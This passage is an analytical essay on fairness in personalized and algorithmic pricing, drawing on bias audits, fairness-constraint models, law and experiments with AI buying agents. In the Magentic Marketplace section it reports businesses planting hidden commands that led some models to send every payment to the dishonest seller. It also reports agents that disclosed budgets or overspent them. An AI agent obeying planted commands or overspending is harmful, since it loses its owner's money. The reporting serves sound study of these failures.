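A repair call gives the agent many proxies for the groups a customer belongs to. A first name usually suggests the caller's sex and sometimes their ethnicity. In a segregated city, an address suggests race, and on the phone the agent also hears the caller's accent and dialect. A caller who explains that her husband uses a wheelchair and can't reach the upstairs bathroom reveals that someone in the household has a disability and that she has a good reason to accept a high quote.

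Removing the obvious clues to a customer's demographic group may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit in which nine language models inferred applicants' demographic identity from the wording of anonymized résumés. Even a customer's choice of product can be a proxy for their group. *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) gives the example of pink razors, which cost more than other razors that work the same way. It also cites a New York City study in which women paid 7% more on average.

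### Direct discrimination, proxies and neutral rules

*Direct discrimination* sets the price using the trait itself. Suppose the plumbing firm usually charges $600 for a repair. Its software finds that women have accepted higher quotes in the past, so it quotes every woman $650 and every man $600.

*Discrimination by proxy* has a similar effect without using the trait itself. Suppose the firm deletes its records of customers' sex, but the software then quotes $700 to callers who ask to see the plumber's identity card, because they tend to accept higher quotes, and $600 to everyone else. If half of women ask and a tenth of men do, women pay $650 on average and men pay $610. If asking predicts willingness to pay more only because most of those who ask are women, the software is still pricing by sex, though less accurately.

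A *neutral rule* can also produce unequal outcomes. Suppose the firm charges everyone $120 for each extra hour of work. Pipes in adapted bathrooms are often hard to reach, so half of disabled customers need an extra hour, compared with a tenth of other customers. Disabled customers then pay $660 on average and other customers pay $612, but the difference covers the extra work.

The identity card produces a $40 price gap and the adapted bathrooms produce a $48 one, so average prices alone can't show whether a firm is discriminating by proxy or recovering its costs.

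Real cases are often harder to classify. Princeton Review, an American tutoring company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for online tutoring, depending on the customer's area. Customers in heavily Asian areas were 1.8 times as likely to get a higher price, whatever their income, according to *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025). The company probably didn't intend to charge by race. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) suggests that it may have tested prices area by area and raised them where people kept buying. Similarly, Kallus and Zhou report that rural customers of the office-supply chain Staples paid more because it set prices according to where its competitors had shops.

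### Car dealers in Chicago

Human sellers quoted different prices to different groups long before software did. For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (1995), Ayres and Siegelman sent 38 testers to bargain for 306 new cars at 153 randomly chosen dealerships around Chicago. Two testers visited each dealership, usually a few days apart, and asked for the same model. One was always a white man, and the other was a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man.

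The researchers chose testers of similar age, education and attractiveness, who wore similar clothes and arrived in similar rented cars. All said they could arrange their own financing. If a dealer asked, they said they had the same kind of job and gave an address in a prosperous neighbourhood.

They also followed the same script. Each tester got a first offer from the dealer, countered with the researchers' estimate of the dealer's cost, and then raised the counteroffer by a set formula until the dealer accepted or refused to continue. The testers didn't know that the study was about discrimination or that someone else would visit the same dealership.

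| Tester | Dealer's average profit at the first offer | At the final offer | Final gap from white men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | $1,019 | $564 | |
| White women | $1,127 | $656 | $92 |
| Black women | $1,337 | $975 | $411 |
| Black men | $1,954 | $1,665 | $1,101 |

The final offers to Black men were nearly 15% above the dealer's cost on average, compared with about 5% for white men. In 43.5% of the pairs, the dealer's first offer to the white man was lower than the price the other tester reached after bargaining. The gap between white women and white men was small enough to be due to chance. *Further Evidence of Discrimination* (Ayres, 1995) describes an earlier Chicago test in which Black women faced the highest markup, more than three times that of white men.

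Ayres and Siegelman first considered whether hostility explained the gaps. If white owners or salespeople wanted extra money for dealing with Black customers, Black testers should have done better at Black-owned dealerships or with Black salespeople. They didn't, although the researchers could identify only nine Black-owned dealerships. Salespeople also spent less time with white men than with the other testers, which would be surprising if they disliked dealing with the others. But hostility may have played some part, since dealers made openly racist or sexist remarks in about 4% of the tests.

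The other explanation is that dealers used race and sex to guess what a customer would pay. Salespeople call this kind of guessing "qualifying the buyer". In a survey from about that time, 61% of Black respondents thought a car's sticker price wasn't negotiable, compared with 31% of white respondents. Dealers opened at the sticker price with 9% of the white male testers and 29% of the other testers. They were also more than two and a half times as likely to ask the other testers how they had got to the dealership. The answer helps a dealer judge how easily a customer could visit a competitor.

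Some evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Black testers who travelled to the suburbs seemed willing to shop around, yet they got no better offers there. Ayres and Siegelman think dealers' guesses about what customers will pay may explain the gaps better than hostility does, but conclude that the data don't strongly support any single theory.

Dealers might quote more to groups with less money on average because a seller's best price for a group can depend more on a few customers with high limits than on the average limit. Suppose a repair costs a firm $400 and everyone in a richer group would pay up to $700. In a poorer group, three-quarters would pay up to $450, and the other quarter, who have no time to call around, would pay up to $1,200. The poorer group's average limit is only about $638, but the firm makes $200 per caller by quoting that group $1,200 and only $50 by quoting it $450.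 It therefore quotes the poorer group $1,200 and the richer group $700, and three-quarters of the poorer group go without the repair.

Records of actual car purchases are consistent with this idea. They show no difference in average markups by race or sex, but minority buyers' markups varied more widely. So the audit's gaps may not reflect what each group pays overall, since real customers don't all bargain from the same script.

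### Audits of names and dialects

Researchers can test a language model in much the same way, by changing only a name. In an early audit, *What's in a Name?* (2024), Haim, Salinas and Nyarko found that models gave worse advice about people whose names suggested that they were women or from racial minorities. The advice was worst for names associated with Black women.

A recent version of the Chicago test found almost no gap. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses between set options instead of writing text. They asked it to choose one of ten opening prices, from $28,750 to $30,895, to offer a car buyer. They changed only the buyer's name. The buyer was always a 30-year-old systems analyst at a bank who lived in an affluent part of Chicago and had independent financing.

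Across 12,500 responses using 125 names, average prices for white, Black and Hispanic men and women were within $11 of each other. In another 12,500, the researchers also stated the buyer's ethnicity and sex. The only clear racial gap was $12.30, in favour of Black buyers.

This result is encouraging, but every buyer had the same job and neighbourhood, so the test couldn't show whether Jev would use an address as a proxy. The scenario also closely resembles a famous study, and a good result on a familiar test may not carry over to an ordinary sale. Jev answered a well-known probability puzzle correctly all 500 times but got an adapted version wrong all 500 times.

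Current models treat men and women differently when advising on pay. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models 80,000 times what salary a job candidate should aim for, changing only the first name and pronouns. All four suggested less for women. The average gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The names were all stereotypically white, so the study doesn't measure racial gaps.

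A model that tells women to ask for less pay might also tell them to settle for a smaller discount, but bias in one task is a poor guide to bias in another. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), models also gave some groups worse salary advice, but when they graded answers to questions, the clear differences favoured women. The models marked women's answers correct more often, even when the answers were wrong.

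How a caller speaks may matter as much as their name. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes tests of ten models in housing scenarios. All ten associated speakers of African American Vernacular English with more negative traits when judging them as possible roommates, and nine did when judging them as neighbours. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), telling models which dialect they were reading made their bias worse.

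A model may treat speakers of some dialects worse without identifying their race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), GPT-5.2 identified users as Black 99% of the time when they said they were, but less than 10% of the time from dialect alone. So even if a firm's agent accurately reports that it can't identify callers' race, it could still treat some callers worse. The dialect audits measured attitudes rather than prices, but a firm could test its own agent's prices with thousands of calls that differ only in dialect.

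### Equal prices, equal access and equal surplus

A firm that finds a price gap between groups has to decide what to equalize. *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* (Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022) compares several rules for two groups. Under equal price, both groups pay the same. Under equal access, the same share of each group buys. Under equal surplus, the average consumer surplus is the same in both groups, counting people who don't buy as zero.

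Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a leaking pipe, and each repair costs the firm $400. Limits are spread evenly from $0 to $800 in group A and from $0 to $1,200 in group B. The table shows the firm's most profitable prices under each rule, based on the linear model of Cohen and colleagues.

| Rule | Price for A / B | Share who buy, A / B | Average surplus, A / B | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
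| None | $600 / $800 | 25% / 33% | $25 / $67 | $18,333 |
| Equal price | $680 / $680 | 15% / 43% | $9 / $113 | $16,333 |
| Equal access | $560 / $840 | 30% / 30% | $36 / $54 | $18,000 |
| Equal surplus | $537 / $878 | 33% / 27% | $43 / $43 | $17,332 |

Equalizing prices makes access much less equal, because group A's price rises and fewer of its members can buy. Equalizing access widens the price gap from $200 to $280. Equalizing prices costs the firm about 11% of its profit, while equalizing access costs about 2%.

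Cohen and colleagues prove that this kind of conflict is general. They add a fourth measure, the average limit of the people who don't buy. A group's average limit follows from its price, its share of buyers, its average surplus and the average limit of its non-buyers. So if two groups have different average limits, no prices can make them match on all four measures.

In the table, equal prices give the largest total surplus, $28,500 compared with $27,500 under no rule. But an equal-price rule can reduce total surplus in other cases. If group B's limits ran up to $1,600, the firm would quote group B $1,000 without any rule. With the rule, it would make the most money by charging everyone $1,000. Group B would gain nothing, and nobody in group A would get a repair.

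The sensible rule depends on what the firm sells. Equal access matters more for vaccines than for garden furniture. Equal prices are easier to defend for an ordinary repair, partly because customers can check them.

Another approach, common in machine learning, is to make a seller's predictions equally accurate for each group. Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026) show in *Learning Fair Demand Models* why this can go wrong for prices. If the seller already predicts each group's demand as well as it can, it can equalize the errors only by making worse predictions about the group it understands better. It could then overestimate or underestimate that group's sensitivity to price, and these two errors would have opposite effects on consumers.

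A seller can also limit price differences without sorting customers into groups. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Utility Fairness in Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning*, study a rule that customers who value a product similarly must get similar prices, however different they are in other ways. The rule limits how steeply the price can rise with a customer's valuation. Let *s* be the slope the rule allows, as a share of the slope the seller would choose, and let customers' valuations have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. When demand is linear, their result amounts to:

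share of revenue lost = (1 − *s*)² × *σ*² / (*μ*² + *σ*²)

If *μ* and *σ* are equal, the seller loses half its revenue by charging everyone the same price (*s* = 0). It loses only 12.5% if prices rise half as steeply as it would like. Halving the price differences therefore costs the seller a quarter as much as removing them.

This rule would stop the firm from quoting very different prices to two people with the same valuation because of their names. But it wouldn't prevent a price gap between groups whose valuations differ, even if one group's valuations are high only because few plumbers serve its area.

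### What anti-discrimination law covers

American law on price discrimination is strongest in lending and insurance. Kallus and Zhou find no clear anti-discrimination principles for prices based on willingness to pay. A federal law from 1866 gives people of every race the same right to make contracts, so a plumber can't charge Black customers more because they are Black. But a customer who sues must prove the discrimination was intentional, which is hard if software learned to charge more in certain districts. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers hotels, restaurants and theatres but not most shops, and its rules for those businesses don't mention sex discrimination.

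States fill some of the gaps. Since 2020, New York has banned charging different prices for similar products because of gender. The ban would cover a firm that quoted women $650 and men $600, but it is less clear whether it would cover one that charged more to callers who asked to see an identity card.

European Union law goes further on race and sex by also prohibiting *indirect discrimination* in the sale of goods and services, where a neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough justification. A seller could probably justify charging more to recover the cost of an extra hour's work, but probably not to earn more from people who accept higher quotes. EU law has no equally broad rule on age or disability in ordinary shops, though some member states do. Poor or rural customers often have no protection as a group, so the people who paid more at Staples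 might have had no claim.

### When nobody intended to discriminate

Suppose the firm works in two districts. A dozen plumbers serve the east, where most residents are white, and only two serve the west, where most are Black. A repair costs the firm $400 in both, and in an open market the price would be $600. The firm's software has no data on race, but it learns that callers in the west will accept $750 and quotes them that. One argument that this is wrong runs as follows:

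1. People in the west have fewer plumbers to choose from, partly because banks and businesses avoided Black neighbourhoods for decades.
2. The extra $150 doesn't cover any extra cost.
3. It is wrong to profit from a disadvantage that people owe to injustice when you could serve them at your normal profit.
4. So it is wrong to charge them the extra $150, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

The firm could reply that it didn't cause the shortage and would charge just as much in a white village with two plumbers. Those villagers may well have a complaint too, because they would also pay more than the going rate. But people in the west are more likely to face similar surcharges elsewhere. Cohen and colleagues cite studies in which Black borrowers paid higher interest on car loans, and Black and Latino borrowers paid more for mortgages even after researchers accounted for risk. If many sellers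 respond to the same history in the same way, the losses add up for the same people.

A better reply is that high prices attract competitors. If $750 repairs bring three more plumbers to the west, prices there should fall, whereas at $600 nobody may come. This is a good defence of high posted prices, but it is weaker for private quotes, because other plumbers can't see them and may never learn that the west is profitable. The second premise could also be false. If pipes in the west are older and take an extra hour to repair, a price of $720 only covers the work.

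A firm that didn't intend the gap and couldn't have known about it is less to blame than a bigot who charges the same prices. But this firm can compare its quotes for similar jobs in the two districts without knowing anyone's race. If it sees the $150 gap and leaves the software unchanged, it has chosen to charge people in the west more.

The argument is weaker when a group pays more because it wants the product more. Cohen and colleagues cite research in which East Asian Americans were 1.5 times as likely as others to buy commercial test preparation. If Princeton Review's customers could choose between many tutoring companies, they had alternatives, unlike the people in the west. But a family in a heavily Asian area who cared little about tutoring would still have got the higher price, because their neighbours were willing to pay more.

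## When the customer has an agent too

If Chloe had a buying agent, it could ask ten plumbers for quotes while she moved the furniture out of the hall. If quotes for her repair are spread evenly between $540 and $690, a single quote averages $615, the lowest of three about $578, and the lowest of ten about $554. Firms would also have less reason to charge her more because of the flood, since a customer with an agent can shop around even during a flood.

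A skilled agent doesn't always give the customer equal bargaining power, so having one may not fully answer Moriarty's complaint that online shops have an advantage their customers can't match. If only one plumber is free, Chloe's agent has no other quotes to bargain with. Two equally skilled agents might then split the gain equally and settle on $750, which is still $150 above the going rate.

### The same fairness rule, and no deal

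Agents can also fail to agree when both sides want a fair split. Xie models a sale in which the seller and the buyer each give their agent a rule that they can't change once bargaining starts. The seller promises to leave the buyer a share *η* of what the purchase is worth. The buyer insists on keeping at least a share *σ*. Neither agent knows the true value, so each applies its rule to its own estimate, *m*ₛ for the seller's agent and *m*ᵦ for the buyer's:

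seller's price = (1 − *η*) × *m*ₛ

buyer's cap = (1 − *σ*) × *m*ᵦ

They trade only if the price is no higher than the cap.

Suppose the firm promises its customers 25% of the value of a repair, and Ben tells his agent to accept only offers that give him at least 25%. The firm's agent estimates that the repair is worth $1,000 to Ben, so it quotes $750. Ben's agent correctly estimates the value at $800, so it will pay at most $600. It rejects the quote, and the leaking pipe isn't repaired.

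The refusal leaves both sides worse off, since Ben would have gained slightly from the repair even at $750. But his agent had good reason to refuse, because his gain would have been only about 6% of what the repair was worth to him.

When both sides use the same percentage, they trade only if the seller's estimate is no higher than the buyer's. If the firm had put the value at $700, it would have quoted $525 and Ben's agent would have accepted. So if the firm is as likely to estimate too high as too low compared with its customers' agents, about half of its quotes will fail. More generally, trade requires

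*m*ₛ / *m*ᵦ ≤ (1 − *σ*) / (1 − *η*)

If the firm promised 40% and Ben still required 25%, the firm's estimate could be up to 25% higher than his agent's and the sale would still go through. If the logarithm of the ratio between the estimates follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, promising 40% raises the share of successful quotes from 50% to about 87%.

Real agents could haggle instead of giving up. Xie suggests letting the buyer's agent prove its cap without revealing the estimate behind it. If Ben's agent proved that it couldn't go above $600, the firm could take a $200 profit instead of losing the sale. But if firms lowered their prices in response to such proofs, every customer would have a reason to set a low cap. A firm that accepted a $450 cap from every customer would make $50 a job, too little to pay for the van.

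A price based on the parts and hours avoids the problem, because neither agent has to estimate what the repair is worth to Ben.

### What a seller can prove

Ben's agent might also refuse because it doesn't believe the firm's promise. Software can help by producing records that another agent can check. Xie distinguishes four things such records could establish, and the table applies them to the plumbing firm.

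| What the firm proves | What Ben's agent learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The owner told the pricing agent to leave customers 25% | Whether the agent did so |
| Data | The agent used the job sheet and not the chat | Whether the job sheet is accurate |
| Execution | The promised program produced the $750 quote | Whether the program's estimate of value is right |
| Link to a sale | A review comes from someone who bought a repair | Whether the reviewer judged the price well |

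Ben's agent needs all of the first three to check a quote fully. Xie's formula multiplies their coverage rates, so if each covers 90% of what it should, the whole chain covers only about 73%.

No record can prove what the repair is worth to Ben, because nobody observes that directly. A record also can't prove that 25% is a fair share. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already separates a customer's signed instructions from the payment, but as Xie points out, it doesn't show that the price was fair.

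In Xie's model, proving what the seller knows can justify a high price if the evidence shows that the purchase is worth a lot. Proving that the seller followed a restrained rule, by contrast, protects the buyer from a price the rule doesn't allow.

One of Xie's examples, with its numbers scaled up to a repair, shows the first effect. A full repair is worth $1,200 to a customer if the rest of the pipe is about to fail, and $400 if it isn't. The two are equally likely. The customer's agent has photographs that are right 72% of the time, and the firm has a pressure test that is right 78% of the time. The photographs suggest that the pipe is sound, so the agent puts the repair's expected value at $624. It keeps 20% of that value for its owner, so it will pay at most $499. If the firm then proves that its pressure test found a weakness, the expected value rises to about $864, and the most the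 agent will pay rises to $691.

That seems reasonable, because the customer has learned something about the pipe. But the firm could also prove that Chloe's hall is under water, and that customers with flooded halls value a repair at about $1,100. The evidence would be sound, and an agent following Xie's rule might accept a higher price because of it, even though Chloe would learn nothing new and no extra repair would take place. "Justify" here means only that the agent has grounds to accept the price. Someone who thinks it wrong to charge for desperation will object just as much when the firm can prove the customer is desperate. Xie accepts that such evidence can leave buyers worse off, and that sellers may supply too much of it.

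Both sides seem to do better when the seller can prove that it follows a restrained pricing rule. In another of Xie's examples, the buyer can't check the seller's conduct and so demands at least 25% of the value, while the seller remains free to charge high prices to buyers it thinks will pay them. Once the seller can prove that it is sticking to a lower price, the buyer needs to demand only 5%. More sales go through, the seller's profit rises by 22%, and the buyer's surplus rises by 19%, before counting the cost of the proof. Xie chose the numbers to show that this can happen, so they aren't evidence of how often it would. A firm may decline to pay for proof that would be worthwhile overall, because part of the benefit goes to customers, who no longer have to check its quotes.

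A buying agent could also discourage overcharging by keeping a record of it. In the model, a seller who quotes above the buyer's cap loses future business even if the buyer refuses the quote, provided the buyer's agent can identify the seller. Chloe may need a plumber once in ten years, but a service that runs agents for thousands of households deals with the same firms every week. A firm could escape its record by trading under a new name, so this works only where changing names is difficult or expensive.

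All of this is theory. Xie calls the work "an analytical paper, not an experimental-results paper" and proposes experiments that could test the theory, but reports no data on real agents or customers.

### Do buying agents shop around?

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) more directly tested the hope that Chloe's agent will compare ten quotes, and the agents did badly. In an artificial market built at Microsoft, customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants or home-improvement contractors. Each customer wanted particular items or services and certain extras, such as parking or a background-checked crew. The customer's agent had to find a business that offered all of them, ask about prices and pay. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the items' average price to the customer, and any other purchase was worth nothing.

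When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers. Customers did worse when the agents had to search for themselves, and worse still when the searches returned more results. Going from three results to a hundred reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they could see.

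They also tended to take the first offer. Across the models, the first proposal to arrive won between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third almost never did. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first offer can lose the customer money when prices differ, as plumbers' quotes do. Suppose three plumbers would charge Chloe $540, $600 and $690, and a fourth firm's quoting agent asks for $1,000 within a second. If her agent accepts the first quote within her limit, she pays $1,000, when waiting a few minutes would have brought three lower quotes.

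Some agents were also easy to fool. Businesses in the experiment added fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden commands to their descriptions. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked on GPT-4o and two small open models, and hidden commands often led those models to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

These were 2025 models with simple instructions, and the customers and businesses were artificial. Newer models may wait for more quotes, and Chloe could tell her agent to wait for three. But the results show that an agent that can compare prices won't necessarily do so.

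### What a weaker agent costs its owner

Two experiments measured what people lose when the other side has a better agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. They compared deals in which it played both sides with deals in which GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models replaced it on one side.

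The other experiment was Project Deal, in which Anthropic had agents trade the belongings of 69 employees. In two of the market's four runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. The prices averaged about $20.

| Who had the weaker agent | Zhu and colleagues | Project Deal |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer | Paid about 1% to 2% more | Paid $2.45 more, about 12% of the average price |
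| The seller | Received 7% to 14% less | Received $2.68 less, about 13% of the average price |

A 2% loss would add $12 to a $600 repair, and a 12% loss would add $72. The difference between the two experiments may come partly from what the buyers knew. Zhu and colleagues' buyers could compare every offer with a retail price, but a second-hand folding bicycle, like most repairs, has no obvious price. The same buyer paid $65 for that bicycle when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

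Project Deal used real belongings, but people exchanged goods after only one run, in which everyone had Opus, so none of Haiku's deals took effect. Still, the owners knew the items and didn't know which run would count, so their opinions are some evidence of fairness. They rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

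Buyers in Project Deal who asked their agents to bargain aggressively paid no less than the others. But instructions did matter in *Agentic Interactions* (2025), an experiment by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra in which people wrote instructions for agents that then bargained for them. The outcomes depended on who had written the instructions, and they varied at least as much as when people bargained in person. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), calls the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency" and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality.

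If a customer and a firm both upgrade their agents, the firm may gain more. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, when GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buying agents got discounts that differed by 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, discounts from different selling agents differed by 14.9 points. On a list price of $1,000, those gaps would be $26 and $149.

Buying agents can also bring back personalized pricing by themselves. The researchers gave the buyers budgets that ranged from below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Agents with larger budgets obtained smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the extremes. This is partly because an agent that can't afford the retail price has to get a discount or walk away. But agents with plenty to spend also tended to accept any price within their budget, despite instructions to get the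 lowest price they could. An agent that knows Chloe would pay $1,100 might therefore settle for $1,000, even if the firm never estimated what she would pay.

Some agents did worse. They told the seller their budget when it asked, and then paid when the seller raised its price above retail. The stronger models didn't overpay in this way. Weak agents also sometimes exceeded their owners' budgets. The smaller Qwen model did so in almost 12% of cases, but only when the budget was below the retail price. The risk of an agent overspending was therefore greatest for people with little money to spend.

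### Keeping the customer's limit private

Even a careful agent can reveal information about its owner by shopping as the owner would, as the headphone experiment showed. Alavi and Nozari conclude that telling the agent to be discreet won't prevent this, and propose three other defences. Nobody has tested them, and each makes the agent less useful.

The first is an intermediary that turns the customer's description into a generic request before passing it to the agent that talks to the seller. "I'm a graduate student and I need headphones for the bus and the library" might become "comfortable wireless headphones with noise cancellation". The seller learns less about what the student can afford, but it can't suggest a cheaper pair that would be good enough for a bus. For Chloe, the intermediary could pass on the burst pipe and the size of the wet floor and leave out the baby and the bonus.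 If it left out the water too, the plumber might come without a pump.

The agent could also rotate profiles, shopping as a different kind of customer each time. A seller then can't rely on any one conversation to tell what kind of customer it has, but the customer gets advice meant for somebody else. The firm might also quote Ana $1,000 on a day when her agent was acting like Chloe, and she would go without her repair. Rotation raises a moral problem too, because an agent that pretends to be a consultant or a pensioner is lying.

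The third defence pools many customers' requests so that no seller can link a conversation to a particular person. This could work for headphones, which are the same for everyone. It is harder for repairs, because each job is different and Chloe can't wait for other customers to need similar work.

If pooling did work, the firm would have to go back to a uniform price of $800, and Ana would lose her $450 quote. She would therefore want to leave the pool and prove that she can't pay more. If enough customers like her left, staying in the pool would reveal that the others can pay more, as silence did in Ali and colleagues' model.

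Customers might lose less if they share information only after agreeing a price. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this with 344 people who bargained in pairs over the sale of a fictional web address. In half of the experiment, a language model interviewed each side privately after they had reached a deal, then proposed a revised deal. The revision replaced the original only if both sides accepted it.

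Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. In 73 of the 75, the proposal did not change the price, and most of the additions were practical terms, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. People in this group rated their agreements fairer than people who had no such help, at 5.55 against 4.84 on a seven-point scale. Some of the difference may come from the attention they got in an interview, which the others did not have.

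Once the price is agreed, a buyer can safely mention a deadline, because the seller can no longer raise the price without the buyer's consent. Chloe could agree on a price from a description of the job and only then explain that the baby is coming home at six. But if she had already agreed to pay $1,000, this kind of help would probably get her a more convenient appointment at the same price, and she might even think the deal fairer than before.

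### Who can afford a good agent

A basic buying agent might be free while a better one costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. If the better agent saves its owner 2% on purchases, it pays for itself only if the owner spends more than $12,000 a year through it. If it saves 12%, the threshold is $2,000. Desperate Chloe might sensibly decide against the better agent and then pay more for her repair than rich Chloe, who would buy it without thinking.

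A seller that could recognise a cheap agent could open with a higher price, and might not even need to estimate the customer's limit. Having a cheap agent would become a proxy for having little money, so poorer customers could end up paying more, which is the opposite of progressive pricing.

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes unequal access to agents from differences in their quality and number. Number matters because someone with fifty agents can approach many plumbers at once. Rich people have always been able to bargain better by hiring lawyers and brokers, but few people hire a broker for an ordinary purchase such as a kettle. Agents could extend the advantage to these purchases.

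*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies. One is a baseline service that gives everybody a reasonably good agent. The other is a system of credentials that lets people's agents deal only with agents of similar ability. The baseline service seems more promising for Chloe, provided the agent is loyal to her and not to the plumbers who advertise on it. Under the credential system, a firm with a strong agent would have to either use a weaker one or turn her away, and she needs to keep every available plumber as an option. The paper also points out that agents could reduce inequality by weakening large online platforms' hold over their users. A customer whose agent can search everywhere depends less on one platform's list of plumbers.

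People who have a good agent may still not let it bargain for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three with help from a model that was better at the games than people are. 44% preferred an adviser that left the decisions to them, and only 19% preferred a delegate that acted for them. Yet only access to the delegate significantly raised the groups' total gains, because people with an adviser often changed or ignored its suggestions. The games rewarded finding trades that helped everyone, so they don't show that a delegate would protect Chloe from a high quote. But they suggest that some people would turn down the most effective help even if it were free. Wanting to make their own decisions is hardly a reason for them to pay more for a repair.

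Other people won't have an agent at all. Someone with water coming through the ceiling may ring the first plumber she thinks of. If the plumber quotes her $1,000 and then quotes a neighbour's agent $600 for the same job, she pays $400 more because she made the call herself.
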